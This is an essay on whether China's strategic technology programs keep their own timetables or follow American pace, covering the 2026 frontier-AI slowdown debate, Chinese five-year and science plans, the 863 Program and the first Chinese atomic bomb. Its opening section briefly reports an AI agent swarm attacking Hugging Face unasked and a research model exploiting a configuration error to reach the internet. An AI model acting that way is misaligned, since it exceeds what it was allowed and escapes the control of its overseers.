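# Do Chinese strategic technology programs follow the American pace or their own plans?

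## The question and how a program's history can answer it

China's strategic technology programs are the large state-backed efforts that gave the country nuclear weapons, crewed spaceflight and hypersonic weapons, and that now aim at advanced chips and quantum technology. They are usually measured against American programs. Whether they also follow the American pace became a practical question in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, head of the American company Anthropic, called for slower development of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Sam Altman, head of its rival OpenAI, agreed almost immediately, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*. The first objection was that China would not slow down. President Donald Trump called the push a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States,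 as KPBS reported in *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), while Chinese state media saw it as a plan to contain China.

### The slowdown so far

Amodei gave two reasons. AI's growing ability to build its own successors, called recursive self-improvement, had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. And in July a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks on their own, had attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, without being asked to. He wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and to let outside evaluators confirm it, but he did not ask for a halt. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. The last step of his plan is to coordinate with authoritarian governments as far as possible. *Trump, Xi are unlikely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting*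 (Forlini, 2026) found neither Trump nor the Chinese leader Xi Jinping interested.

OpenAI had begun to slow down before Amodei wrote. In August, after halting training of its latest models for two weeks, it held off on the largest training run it had ever planned (ARY News, *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack*, 2026). In September it stopped training again because a research model had exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It resumed on 1 October after an 11-day pause (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026; The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*).

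Anthropic took its main step on 30 November, when Amodei announced that it had put off pre-training its next model until at least January 2027. Pre-training is the long, expensive first stage of building a model, in which it learns from a vast body of text. Amodei stressed that no security incident had forced the delay, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait between training each model that advances the frontier and using it in research on better ones. Dozens of engineers have moved from capability work to safety and security, and more than 100 other employees are to follow, but smaller-scale research goes on, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). Also on 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman proposed in OpenAI's *People must remain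 in control of the future* to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Both companies have acknowledged that slowing down makes them lose ground to competitors, and both have kept releasing frontier models. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November, according to the Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026).

OpenAI stopped some of its training for two weeks and then for 11 days, and Anthropic has delayed one stage of one model by at least six weeks. A Chinese laboratory would hardly have had time to notice these pauses and change course, so the events of 2026 cannot yet show how China responds to an American slowdown. Longer pauses are under discussion. Amodei wants a law that would bar companies from using a much stronger model to improve its successor for some 60 to 90 days, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期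 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). Representative Greg Casar has proposed a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, as Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). The older Chinese programs are the closest thing to a precedent for a slowdown lasting years.

Amodei answers the objection about China in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He calls stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and he wants the United States to seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls on chips. The commentator Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), summarizes the argument as saying that the United States has other ways to hold China back and a lead large enough to allow reasonable precautions. Trump assumes that China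 would keep going if the Americans eased off. Amodei allows that China might want to, but he counts on a shortage of advanced chips to limit its speed. Nobody disputes that China competes with the United States, but that doesn't settle which of them is right.

### Four questions in place of one

In what follows, pace means the speed at which a program reaches its milestones. Why someone started the program and what it builds are separate matters. To say that a Chinese program "follows" the American one can mean several things, and it helps to ask about them one at a time:

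- What started the program? A rival's test or announcement may have prompted it, but so may a group of scientists with access to a leader, or an industry in need of orders.
- What fixed its direction? Engineers may copy a rival's design, pick a cheaper route to the same goal, or build something the rival doesn't have.
- Who set its dates, and with what in mind?
- What happened to it when the American effort sped up, stalled or stopped?

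An invented case shows how much the answers can differ. Besland opens a crewed research station on the sea floor at 3,000 meters. Within weeks the cabinet of its rival, Arland, votes to build one at the same depth. Besland's move therefore starts Arland's program and sets much of its direction. Arland's engineers say they need ten years to set up a foundry for titanium hulls, and the cabinet schedules the station's opening for year twelve, the republic's centenary. In year four a fire closes Besland's station and its parliament cuts off funding, but Arland spends as much in year five as it did in year four. In year seven Besland resumes its program with twice the budget, and Arland keeps its opening date. Arland's station opens two years late, in year fourteen, because the foundry's first hulls cracked.

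Two historians could both have the facts right and still disagree about whether Arland followed Besland. One who looked only at how the program began would call Arland a follower, while one who had only the budgets and the calendar might conclude that Arland's cabinet planned without regard to Besland.

Suppose instead that Arland's engineers had relied on hull drawings that Besland published every year. After the fire, Besland publishes no new drawings, and Arland's program slows down although its cabinet has decided nothing. From outside, this looks the same as a slowdown caused by a cabinet that lost interest when its rival dropped out. People who argue about China and AI often fail to separate whether China would choose to slow down from whether it could keep up its speed without American work to learn from.

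### Planned speed and real speed

Action and reaction is the view that a state speeds up, slows down or changes a program in response to what a rival does. The simplest case is an arms race, in which each side builds more weapons because the other does. If the rival's effort drives the program, the program should also slow when the rival's effort does.

A domestic timetable is a milestone date that Chinese leaders or planners set for their own reasons, whatever a rival does in the meantime. The date may be based on the end of a planning period, an anniversary, or an engineer's estimate of how long the work takes. A program with a domestic timetable can still have a rival as its target, as Arland's did.

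A target date is only an intention. A program's actual speed depends on its bottleneck, the input whose shortage holds back the rest, such as enriched uranium for a bomb or chip-making machines for a semiconductor plant. A country with enough physicists but too little enriched uranium does not get a bomb sooner by training more physicists. A program can therefore miss a date its leaders sincerely meant to meet, or suddenly run ahead of its plan when a new plant opens or a foreign supplier agrees to sell.

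Suppose the Chinese state wants a program to move at speed *d* + *r* × *u*, where *u* is the speed of the American effort, *d* is the part of the desired speed that reflects China's own reasons, and *r* measures how strongly the state responds to the Americans. If the bottleneck allows a top speed of *b*, the program moves at whichever is smaller, *d* + *r* × *u* or *b*. On a strict domestic timetable, *r* is zero.

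Suppose *d* = 2, *r* = 0.5 and *b* = 3, with speeds in milestones per decade, and the American speed is 4. The state wants 4 milestones per decade but gets 3. If the American speed halves, the state wants 3 and still gets 3. It has reacted to its rival, but outsiders can't tell because the bottleneck held the program at 3 in both cases. The program falls to 2 only if the American effort stops altogether.

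In the AI case, *r* can be negative if leaders see a rival's trouble as their chance and push harder. And *b* may depend on *u*. Where Chinese engineers learn from American work, an American slowdown lowers the ceiling on Chinese speed, and the program slows even when *r* is zero. Export controls on chips also affect *b*, and this is the part of Amodei's argument that doesn't depend on what Chinese leaders want.

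### What would count as evidence

Strong evidence that China follows the American pace would be a Chinese decision to move a date or raise a budget soon after an American move, along with a document from the time that gives the American move as the reason. A Chinese program that slowed down after its American counterpart did would be even stronger evidence. The evidence favors domestic planning if Chinese planners set a date before the American move and kept it afterwards, if dates cluster at the ends of planning periods, and if delays came from problems with materials and machines.

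The timing of programs can mislead in three ways. New techniques reach both countries at about the same time, so two programs can speed up together without either responding to the other. Decisions also take years to lead to tests and launches, so a Chinese test the year after an American one usually results from a much older decision. Finally, if officials in Beijing set a date by guessing where the Americans would be in fifteen years, that date could stay fixed even though expected American progress strongly influenced it.

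A stalled American program avoids much of this problem, because the two views disagree most about what China does then. Made-up figures can illustrate the difference. Suppose a Chinese program speeds up after an American one in 80 percent of cases if China reacts to its rival, and in 50 percent if it keeps its own timetable, because of the shared techniques. Seeing both programs speed up then favors reaction by only 8 to 5. Suppose also that a Chinese program holds its speed through a five-year American stall in 20 percent of cases if China reacts, and in 80 percent if it keeps its own timetable. A program that holds its speed then favors the domestic timetable by 4 to 1. The real figures are unknown, but a stall will usually distinguish the two views better than a speed-up.

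Even so, a stall in the American program can be hard to interpret. A Chinese program that speeds up during it may be following its own plan, or its leaders may be reacting to an opening. They could react only if the stall was visible from Beijing at the time, and a historian with the American budget figures may see it more clearly than any Chinese official did. The Americans may also have kept publishing research while missing their tests, in which case Chinese engineers could still learn as much from them as before.

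The reason for a stall matters most for AI. A program that stops because its tests fail gives other countries reason to doubt the technology. Amodei wants to slow down because the models are improving faster than anyone can make them safe, and a planner in another country could take that as proof that the technology works. So a past Chinese program that kept its pace while the American one was failing is only a partial guide to what China would do if the Americans slowed down on purpose.

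### What the sources are worth

Official Chinese histories stress self-reliance and tend to play down foreign help, copied designs and decisions made in alarm at a rival. This biases them toward the conclusion that programs follow China's own plans. An official historian's admission of foreign help or a missed date is therefore stronger evidence than a long account of independent effort.

American assessments of Chinese threats tend to predict fast progress, because the officials who write them have to prepare for bad cases and some need the threat to get a budget. These forecasts can make a Chinese program look late when it was not. If American analysts expect a Chinese weapon by a certain year and it arrives five years later, it is easy to write that the program slipped, even though the date was an American guess that nobody in China had set.

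Because many Chinese records are closed, historians often know the exact day of a test but can only estimate when someone chose that date, and the answer depends on that choice. Dates that planners published in advance are the most useful evidence because nobody can adjust them to fit the outcome. Tests detected by foreign instruments are the next most useful, though they show how fast a program actually moved and reveal little about its planners' intentions. Memoirs help explain motives but are poor sources for dates.

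The American side of the AI story needs some of the same caution. Most of what is known about the 2026 slowdown comes from the companies' own announcements, and the companies have a stake in the matter. Each new model costs more than the last, and Semafor editor Reed Albergotti, cited by UA.News, thinks slowing down suits the laboratories for that reason. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with nearly as much access as employees, who could eventually check such announcements.

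## How five-year plans and long-range science plans set dates

Most of the dates that Chinese planners publish in advance come from five-year plans and long-range science plans. The five-year plan is the state's main planning document. China has issued them since 1953, and the fifteenth covers 2026 to 2030. Long-range science plans run for ten years or more, so each spans several five-year plans.

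### From the Party's recommendations to a local budget

The procedure behind a five-year plan is decades old, but it became law only on 12 March 2026, when the National People's Congress, China's legislature, passed the Law on National Development Plans. According to China Daily's *China adopts law on national development planning* (2026), the law formalizes a sequence in which the Communist Party recommends, the government drafts and the legislature approves. Wei (2026), in *Law on National Development Plans*, printed the successive drafts of the law next to the final text. Under that text, a technology target travels like this:

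1. The Party's Central Committee issues recommendations for the next five years.
2. The State Council, China's cabinet, has its planning department draft the plan together with other ministries. The drafters must commission studies, consult experts and the public, and check that money and resources will suffice. Universities, think tanks and industry associations help them.
3. The Central Committee and the State Council review the draft. The legislature's finance committee then examines it, and the full legislature votes.
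4. Ministries write sector plans, which have to agree with the national plan on goals, main tasks and large projects. The State Council's AI plan of 2017 is an older example of a plan for one sector.
5. The government divides the main figures into yearly targets and spends central funds first on the tasks and projects in the plan.
6. Each province sends its own draft plan to the national planning department so that the two fit together. The provincial legislature then approves it.

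The legislature's vote comes too late to change much. At the March session, 2,758 delegates voted for the fifteenth plan, one voted against it and two abstained (Wei 2026). A ministry that wants the plan to include a date or a project for its technology has to secure it earlier, in the Party's recommendations or during the drafting.

Planners label each main indicator as binding or anticipatory. For a binding indicator, the central government assigns responsibility to specific ministries and provinces. Planners use an anticipatory indicator for results they expect and hope for, which the state supports mainly through favorable policies. EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, an English translation of the adopted text, contains 20 main indicators, of which 8 are binding and cover schooling, energy, the environment and grain. The three indicators for innovation are all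 anticipatory. Planners want spending on research and development (R&D) to grow by more than 7 percent a year, high-value patents to rise from 16 to more than 22 per 10,000 people, and core digital industries to grow from 10.5 to 12.5 percent of GDP.

No official is held accountable for a technology target in the way a governor is for air pollution. When superiors assess officials, they are still supposed to consider how well those officials carried out the plan as a whole, and a project named in the plan gets priority for central government funding.

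By law, the national plan can be changed midway only if the State Council proposes the change after an evaluation, the Central Committee agrees, and the legislature's standing committee approves and publishes it. Ministries can adjust sector plans under looser rules, so a date for chips or AI in a sector plan is easier to move than a figure in the national plan.

### The twelve-year science plan of 1956

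China's first long-range science plan grew partly out of a proposal by V. A. Kovda, a Soviet soil scientist who advised the president of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In January 1955 he suggested that China plan its research nationally. Wang (2015) traces the proposal through the Chinese leadership in *The Chinese developmental state during the Cold War*. He thinks the government took it up mainly because its leaders had decided early that year to build nuclear weapons, although Kovda's report did not mention defense.

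The twelve-year science plan begun in 1956 was set to end in 1967 because Mao Zedong thought peace would probably last about ten more years, and because 1967 was the expected last year of the third five-year plan. Premier Zhou Enlai announced in January 1956 that China's most urgently needed fields should approach the world's most advanced level by 1967. But Mao had told a group of businessmen in October 1955 that China would need at least fifty years and perhaps seventy-five, or fifteen five-year plans, to catch up with and surpass the United States.

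About 1,000 scientists proposed problems for the plan, and some 600 specialists then spent four to five months in a Beijing hotel turning the proposals into one document. The final plan, based on a list of 53 projects that the Academy had already drawn up, had 57 tasks. Six areas got emergency treatment: the atomic bomb, missiles, radio electronics, automation, semiconductors and computers. The government founded new institutes for some of these in the same year.

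Foreign knowledge shaped the plan's contents more than its dates. Qian Xuesen, a rocket scientist who had advised the US Air Force before returning to China, persuaded the planners to put missiles ahead of aircraft. He argued that a missile's materials need not be as good as an aircraft's because a missile flies only once. In 1957 about 700 Soviet specialists reviewed the plan and wrote some 1,200 pages of comments. The Chinese government used the plan as a blueprint for negotiating more Soviet aid.

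### The 863 Program

In 1983 President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, which critics called "Star Wars", a research program on shooting down nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Chinese space scientists discussed it at a symposium in Hebei province, along with the road map for their own space industry, according to China Daily's *Program's origin began at symposium in Hebei*. Western European governments responded to Reagan in 1985 with a civilian research program, Eureka. By early 1986 Chinese scientists could see several rich countries spending heavily on new technology.

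On 3 March 1986 four senior scientists who had worked on China's bomb, missile or satellite programs wrote to Deng Xiaoping, China's paramount leader. They were Wang Daheng, an optics specialist; Wang Ganchang, a nuclear physicist; Yang Jiachi, an expert in satellite control; and Chen Fangyun, a radio engineer. They proposed that China track the strategic high technology being developed abroad and do its own research in the same fields. Deng approved the proposal two days later and told officials to decide quickly. The resulting program was named 863 after the year and month of the letter.

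Official accounts differ on how much the American program influenced the 863 Program. *National High-tech R&D Program (863 Program)*, from China's Ministry of Science and Technology, describes the scientists as responding to a worldwide technological revolution and competition, and does not mention Reagan's initiative. China Daily's account begins with Star Wars. Other influences, such as Eureka, could have played a part in the three years between Reagan's speech and the letter, but the discussion in Hebei makes it hard to believe that the American program was irrelevant.

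Reagan's program was meant to defend against missiles, whereas China's 863 Program covered seven fields: biology, information technology, astronautics, lasers, automation, energy and new materials. Its planners also wanted to commercialize the results, according to China Daily's *863 Program* (2009). The military was involved too. RSIS (2013), a school of international studies in Singapore, described the 863 Program as a program for dual-use technologies, those with both civilian and military applications.

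Program 863 also had a much smaller budget than the American Strategic Defense Initiative. An encyclopedia article, *Program 863*, puts state funding at around 11 billion yuan, apparently for all fifteen years of its first phase. That is a little over 3 billion dollars at the 1986 exchange rate, or about 200 million a year. Congress gave the Strategic Defense Initiative between 3 and 4 billion dollars a year in the late 1980s. With so much less money, spread across seven fields, Chinese planners can hardly have expected to match the American missile defense program.

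Once Deng had approved the program, its schedule followed the Chinese planning calendar. It ran through three five-year plans, and in April 2001 the State Council renewed it for the Tenth Five-Year Plan. The ministry then set 2005, the last year of that plan, as the new date by which China should approach or catch up with the international leaders in selected areas of information technology. In 2016 the government merged 863 into a larger research program.

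The Clinton administration ended the Strategic Defense Initiative in 1993, renaming the organization that ran it and giving priority to defending against shorter-range missiles. The 863 Program continued for another 23 years. This is only weak evidence that a program prompted by a foreign move can afterwards keep its own timetable, because most of 863 had little to do with missile defense, and American work on computers, biotechnology and materials, which Chinese scientists were also following, did not stall.

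The ministry wanted the renewed 863 program to move from "pacing front-runners" to "leap-frog" development from 2001 on. In doing so, it admitted that 863 had spent its first fifteen years trying to keep up with foreign leaders. Planners had taken their research topics from foreign laboratories but set their deadlines at the end of Chinese plans.

### The plan for 2006 to 2020

The next major long-range plan came out in early 2006 and ran to 2020, the last year of the thirteenth five-year plan and the year by which the Party had promised a "moderately prosperous society". Planners wanted China to be spending 2.5 percent of GDP on R&D by then and to have cut its dependence on foreign technology to below 30 percent.

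The plan's main new feature was a set of 16 national megaprojects. The 863 program had funded research across whole fields, but each megaproject had to deliver a particular product or capability. The projects included advanced chips, chip-making equipment, a large airliner, nuclear reactors, crewed spaceflight and lunar exploration. The government did not publish the full list at first because some projects were military. RSIS observed in 2013 that China was increasingly pursuing its military technology ambitions through selected megaprojects.

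Megaprojects make it easier for outsiders to see whether a program is late, because an airliner's first flight has a clear date and progress in new materials does not. The C919 airliner was supposed to fly in 2014 and reach customers in 2016. It first flew in 2017, and its manufacturer delivered the first one in December 2022. The delay came from the manufacturer's inexperience with large jets and from engineering and certification that took longer than it had expected, rather than from any American slowdown.

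### What the fifteenth plan promises

In EUCLERA's translation of the technology chapters of the fifteenth five-year plan, planners call for "unconventional measures" to achieve decisive breakthroughs in chips, machine tools, scientific instruments and basic software. They also intend to launch another round of major science projects with a horizon of 2035, the year by which the Party wants to have basically achieved "socialist modernisation".

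The specific goals include:

- **Chips:** better mature and advanced manufacturing processes, high-performance processors, denser memory, and more Chinese equipment and materials.
- **AI:** high-performance AI chips and the software to run them, new model designs, and research on interpretability, which means working out how a model reaches its answers.
- **Quantum technology:** a communication network that links ground stations and satellites, and a fault-tolerant quantum computer that can run any quantum program.
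- **Space:** a reusable heavy-lift rocket, further planetary missions, and feasibility studies for an international research station on the Moon.

The boxes in the plan that list these goals give no quantities or years. Elsewhere, the planners set 2030 targets of about 110 gigawatts of nuclear power, at least 100 gigawatts of offshore wind power and 500,000 base stations for an improved version of 5G, all of which Chinese companies already know how to build. For technologies that nobody in China has mastered yet, the planners gave a direction but no date other than the end of the plan itself in 2030.

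This lets the leadership speed up or slow down work on frontier technology without formally changing the plan. It can alter budgets and sector plans, and the plan itself provides for regular adjustments to the list of "industries of the future". Outsiders could therefore conclude very little about Chinese AI from an unchanged plan after an American slowdown.

The plan calls for the armed forces to reach their centenary goal "on schedule", which means by 2027, a hundred years after the founding of the People's Liberation Army. The anniversary makes this a clear example of a domestic timetable, although the goal concerns the army's ability to deal with foreign rivals.

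### How often planners hit their targets

How well the plans met their targets depends on which targets one counts and how demanding they were. Wang reports that by 1963 Chinese officials believed 50 of the 57 tasks in the 1956 plan, or 88 percent, had reached the goals set for 1962. But those goals represented the state of the art in the 1940s, as the same officials recognized, and China was still far behind in most fields.

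Kawamura, in *On the History of Science and Technology Policy in China, Part 1*, is much less positive about the science plans between 1959 and 1976. He finds that they produced nuclear weapons and long-range missiles, but that many of the others "did not progress at all", which he blames on the mass campaigns of the Great Leap Forward and the Cultural Revolution. The figure of 50 out of 57 is consistent with his finding because it came from an interim count before the Cultural Revolution. In 1963, four years before the 1956 plan was due to end, officials replaced it with a new one for 1963 to 1972.

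The original target date for China's first satellite was political, and the engineers were not experienced enough to meet it. Chinese leaders took up the idea after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, and they wanted a satellite in orbit before 1 October 1959, the tenth anniversary of the People's Republic. The American research institute NBR (2024) notes that officials put the project on hold in January 1959 to gain experience with smaller research rockets. They revived it in 1965, and the satellite launched in 1970.

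More recent plans have a better record, at least for figures that the government publishes. The fourteenth plan, for 2021 to 2025, called for 12 high-value patents per 10,000 people, and China reached 16. Core digital industries were to make up 10 percent of GDP and made up 10.5 percent in 2024. Both targets were anticipatory. China narrowly missed a binding target to cut carbon dioxide emissions per unit of GDP by 18 percent. They fell by 17.7 percent according to the fifteenth plan, which nevertheless describes the main objectives as "accomplished with success" and sets the next target at 17 percent.

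R&D spending is the clearest case of a technology target that planners kept missing. They wanted it to reach 2 percent of GDP by 2010, 2.2 percent by 2015 and 2.5 percent by 2020. It reached less than 1.8 percent in 2010, 2.1 percent in 2015 and 2.4 percent in 2020. Planners missed the first target partly because GDP grew by about 11 percent a year from 2006 to 2010, and they had assumed 7.5 percent. If GDP had grown as planned, the same R&D spending would have come to slightly more than 2 percent of it. For the fourteenth plan, officials switched to a target of more than 7 percent annual growth in R&D spending, and they kept it for the fifteenth. Spending has since passed the old goal of 2.5 percent of GDP, reaching 2.8 percent by 2025.

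Targets can also disappear from one plan to the next. The fourteenth plan had a binding target for reducing energy use per unit of GDP, but the fifteenth plan's 20 main indicators do not include one. A plan can omit a date without withdrawing it. Climate Policy Radar's *15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) notes that the new plan omits the target years for peak emissions (2030) and carbon neutrality (2060), which the previous plan included. The new plan still promises to peak emissions "on schedule", so the omission does not show that the leadership has given up on 2030.

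Local politics also cause plans to drift. China Policy's *Two Sessions* (2026) lists staff and leadership changes and individual officials' vanity projects, and it describes the new planning law as an attempt to return decisions about plans to the center. The law may also make it harder for outsiders to count missed targets, a concern raised in Trivium China's *New law signals reduced public oversight of five-year plan implementation* (2026). The drafts that Wei compared show one such change. The later drafts required the government to publish its midterm evaluation of the plan, while the final text requires it to do so "in an appropriate manner".

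### Do the plans steer technology?

Some scholars think planning explains much of China's success. Tang, in *Governance by Planning*, credits it with helping to produce rapid growth and long-term social stability. Harris (2026), in *Plenums and Plans in China*, is more skeptical, arguing that five-year plans have become more regular since 1979 but less prescriptive and less essential to economic development. The most skeptical view is that a plan mainly lists what ministries, scientists and companies wanted to do anyway.

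The history of the science plans offers some support to both sides. In 1956 the Academy's own list of projects became the basis of the national plan, and the leadership had decided to build the bomb a year earlier. Wang calls the plan a political compromise rather than the vision of a united leadership. Scientists got a task on basic theory added after they complained that practical work was crowding it out. The 863 Program also fits the skeptical view, because its fields included lasers, automation and space, which were close to what the four scientists whose letter proposed it had worked on.

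Yet the planners of 1956 also overruled scientists. Many scientists wanted to advance slowly on a broad front, and some asked for the plan's slogan to include laying a solid foundation. The political leaders refused and concentrated people and money on a few fields. New institutes for semiconductors and computers followed within months. China probably would not have built up those fields as quickly if every discipline had continued its own program.

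The fifteenth plan seems to blur the distinction further. It is meant to give companies more say in national decisions on innovation and to bring suitable company projects into the state's science programs. A project may therefore appear in the plan because a company is already working on it. Being listed still helps the company, since it can bring state money, land and quicker permits.

The disagreement bears on whether Beijing could slow a technology down. If the plans steer development, removing a project from them should have a large effect. If they mostly reflect what others want, the effect depends on how much the project relies on the state. A weapons institute that depends on state funds would have to stop, but a private company with its own revenue could carry on until officials restricted it directly.

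## The atomic and hydrogen bombs after the Soviet withdrawal

On 15 January 1955, a year before work on the twelve-year science plan began, Mao and the Party's top officials heard reports on uranium finds and nuclear physics and approved a nuclear weapons program. Mao told them that China could succeed with or without Soviet help, according to *Between Aid and Restriction* (Shen and Xia, 2012), a study of Chinese and Russian archives.

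American threats were a large part of the reason China sought the bomb. In September 1954 Chinese guns began heavily bombarding Jinmen, a small island off the Chinese coast held by the rival government in Taiwan, and in the crisis that followed the United States threatened China with nuclear attack. Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, considers this crisis central to Mao's decisions. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo, the Party's leading body, that China had to have the bomb if it did not want others to bully it. But he had been interested in the bomb before the crisis. Stalin showed him a film of the first Soviet atomic test in early 1950, and Shen and Xia think it strengthened his resolve to have a Chinese bomb.

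The United States therefore did much to start the program. It had little to do with the early schedule, which depended on Moscow.

### What the Soviet Union supplied

At first the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered help only with civilian research. Soviet engineers helped build a research reactor and a particle accelerator near Beijing, and Soviet geologists helped look for uranium. In June 1957 Khrushchev's rivals tried to remove him. Mao supported him, and Shen and Xia believe the accord that the two governments signed on 15 October 1957 was Mao's reward. Under it, Moscow would provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb with blueprints, sell China equipment for enriching uranium, and supply the first uranium gas for it. A follow-up agreement in September 1958 set 1959 or 1960 as the completion date for the projects. In June 1958 Mao had told his generals that China could make atomic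 bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles with ten years of effort.

Relations between the two allies worsened before the model arrived. In the summer of 1958 the Chinese shelled Jinmen again without consulting Moscow. During the fighting an American-made Sidewinder air-to-air missile landed without exploding. Soviet specialists asked for it, but the Chinese kept it for months and then handed it over without its heat-seeking sensor. On 20 June 1959 the Soviet Party leadership wrote to Beijing that it was holding back the model and the design data. The stated reason was that Western governments might abandon the Geneva talks on a nuclear test ban if they learned of the transfer. The letter added that China would need at least two more years to produce material for a bomb and had no use for the design data before then. The Chinese later gave their first bomb the code name 596, after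 the year and month of this letter.

Some Soviet aid continued for another year, but it dwindled after the two leaderships quarreled in October 1959. By 23 August 1960 the last Soviet specialists in the nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them. Of the 30 projects that the Soviet Union had promised to help with, nine were complete in September 1960. The mechanical designs for 16 and the equipment for 13 were complete or nearly so. Chinese officials had to shut down nine projects for lack of Soviet equipment and materials.

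Training had gone further than construction. Some 260 Chinese had trained in nuclear engineering and design. A former head of the Academy's Institute of Physics recalled that the institute had about 60 nuclear physicists when a Soviet team arrived in May 1957, and 6,000 people when the team's leader left in November 1959. Soviet weapon designers had lectured in China on a 1951 bomb, each covering only the part he had worked on. Moscow had refused to share a more advanced design, and it had not shared the technology for the barriers that an enrichment plant depends on.

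Chinese engineers had to start up the enrichment plant, make the uranium gas for it, and design a bomb without a model to copy. Shen and Xia conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the Soviet agreements, and that the withdrawal slowed the program, perhaps considerably. The exact delay is unknown, but it was at most four years, since the Soviets had promised finished plants by 1960 and China had its first bomb material in January 1964, and a famine caused part of it.

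### A timetable without Moscow

In July 1959, weeks after the Soviet letter, Premier Zhou Enlai told the officials in charge that the leadership planned to spend eight years on the bomb, starting from the beginning with China's own resources. The nuclear ministry then set targets of a breakthrough in three years, command of the technology in five, and a stock of bombs in eight. Counted from the summer of 1959, these fell in 1962, 1964 and 1967. Moscow had forced the Chinese to draw up a new schedule, but its dates seem to be estimates of how long the work would take.

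China still sought foreign knowledge while developing the bombs on its own. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran defense science, wrote to Mao in July 1960 that China should rely on itself but also collect far more scientific intelligence from capitalist countries, since the Soviet Union was cutting off access. Zhou added that officials should buy all essential technical material that Western countries would sell and acquire the rest by other means. Mao told a Party meeting that month that it was fine if Khrushchev withheld advanced technology, because the debt would have been hard to repay.

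By 1961 the program had serious opponents in China. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign for rapid industrialization, had led to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, and the government was cutting investment. But in July the Central Committee ordered other ministries to give the nuclear ministry experienced engineers, factory directors, physicians and a team of shaft diggers, and to move its supplies as military freight. The same summer, officials at a defense conference in the resort of Beidaihe argued over whether to continue the program. Opponents said that the bomb cost too much, that it had little chance without Soviet help, and that the money would be better spent on the economy and conventional weapons. Nie and the foreign minister, Chen Yi, wanted to continue. Chen said that China should build the bomb even if people had to pawn their trousers.

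The leaders sent Zhang Aiping, a deputy chief of the general staff, to see how far the work had come. He toured the plants in the autumn and reported that a test in 1964 was possible if other ministries helped enough. In September 1962 the nuclear ministry proposed a two-year plan for a test in 1964, or in the first half of 1965 at the latest. Mao approved the plan in November, and the leadership created a special commission to carry it out, with Zhou as chairman and seven vice premiers and seven ministers as members. A commission of that rank could settle a shortage of steel or railway wagons in one meeting, so the nuclear ministry would not have to bargain with each supplier.

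In this dispute, foreign rivals were a reason to have a bomb, but the date for it came from Zhang Aiping's tour of the plants. The program came closest to stopping in 1961, because of hunger and a shortage of money in China.

### How enriched uranium limited the date

Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the kind that sustains an explosive chain reaction, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. A bomb like the Chinese one needs uranium with about 90 percent uranium-235, and a gaseous diffusion plant at Lanzhou, in northwestern China, was to supply it. In gaseous diffusion, engineers turn the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pump it through a barrier full of microscopic pores. Molecules with uranium-235 are a little lighter and faster than the others, so slightly more of them get through.

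Each pass can raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.43 percent. The two kinds of molecule have masses of 349 and 352, so their speeds differ by a factor of only 1.0043, the square root of the ratio of their masses. Going from 0.7 to 90 percent uranium-235 means raising the uranium ratio by a factor of about 1,250, which takes nearly 1,700 passes even in a perfect plant. Real plants need several thousand. The passes run one after another, so a shortage of barriers, pumps or gas at one point holds up all the later ones.

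Lanzhou produced its first bomb-grade uranium in January 1964. Deng Jiaxian, who led the theoretical work, had already submitted a preliminary design for the bomb in March 1963, and part of his division had then moved on to the hydrogen bomb (Zhang 2024, *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb*). So a better design team would not have brought the test forward. After January, the plants still had to accumulate enough uranium and shape it into a core, and the army had to prepare the test site. The test followed nine months later, and an order from Mao could hardly have saved more than a few of those months.

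Plutonium, the other material for a bomb, was not a faster route to one. After the Soviets left, the ministry concentrated on Lanzhou and postponed work on its plutonium reactor. In July 1965 it reported that it still had no plutonium.

### October or spring

With the bomb almost ready, the special commission met on 16 and 17 September 1964 to discuss when to test it. On 21 September Zhou wrote to Mao with three options. China could test that year, ideally between mid-October and early November. It could test in April or May 1965, together with practice bomb drops from aircraft. Or, for strategic reasons, it could wait until it had built a second set of nuclear bases and begun producing missiles and warheads.

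Mao chose the earliest date. He reasoned that the bomb was for frightening people and China would not necessarily use it, so China might as well test it soon. The following January, he said that China would make only a few bombs, to scare its enemies and embolden itself. The arsenal stayed small for a long time.

Zhou later explained that the leadership had waited to test the bomb until after a conference of non-aligned countries, where India had sought a motion against a Chinese test and found only two votes. He then let the commanders at the Lop Nur test site, in China's far west, choose a day between 15 and 20 October based on the weather. They set off the bomb on 16 October 1964, with a yield of about 20 kilotons, the energy of 20,000 tons of TNT.

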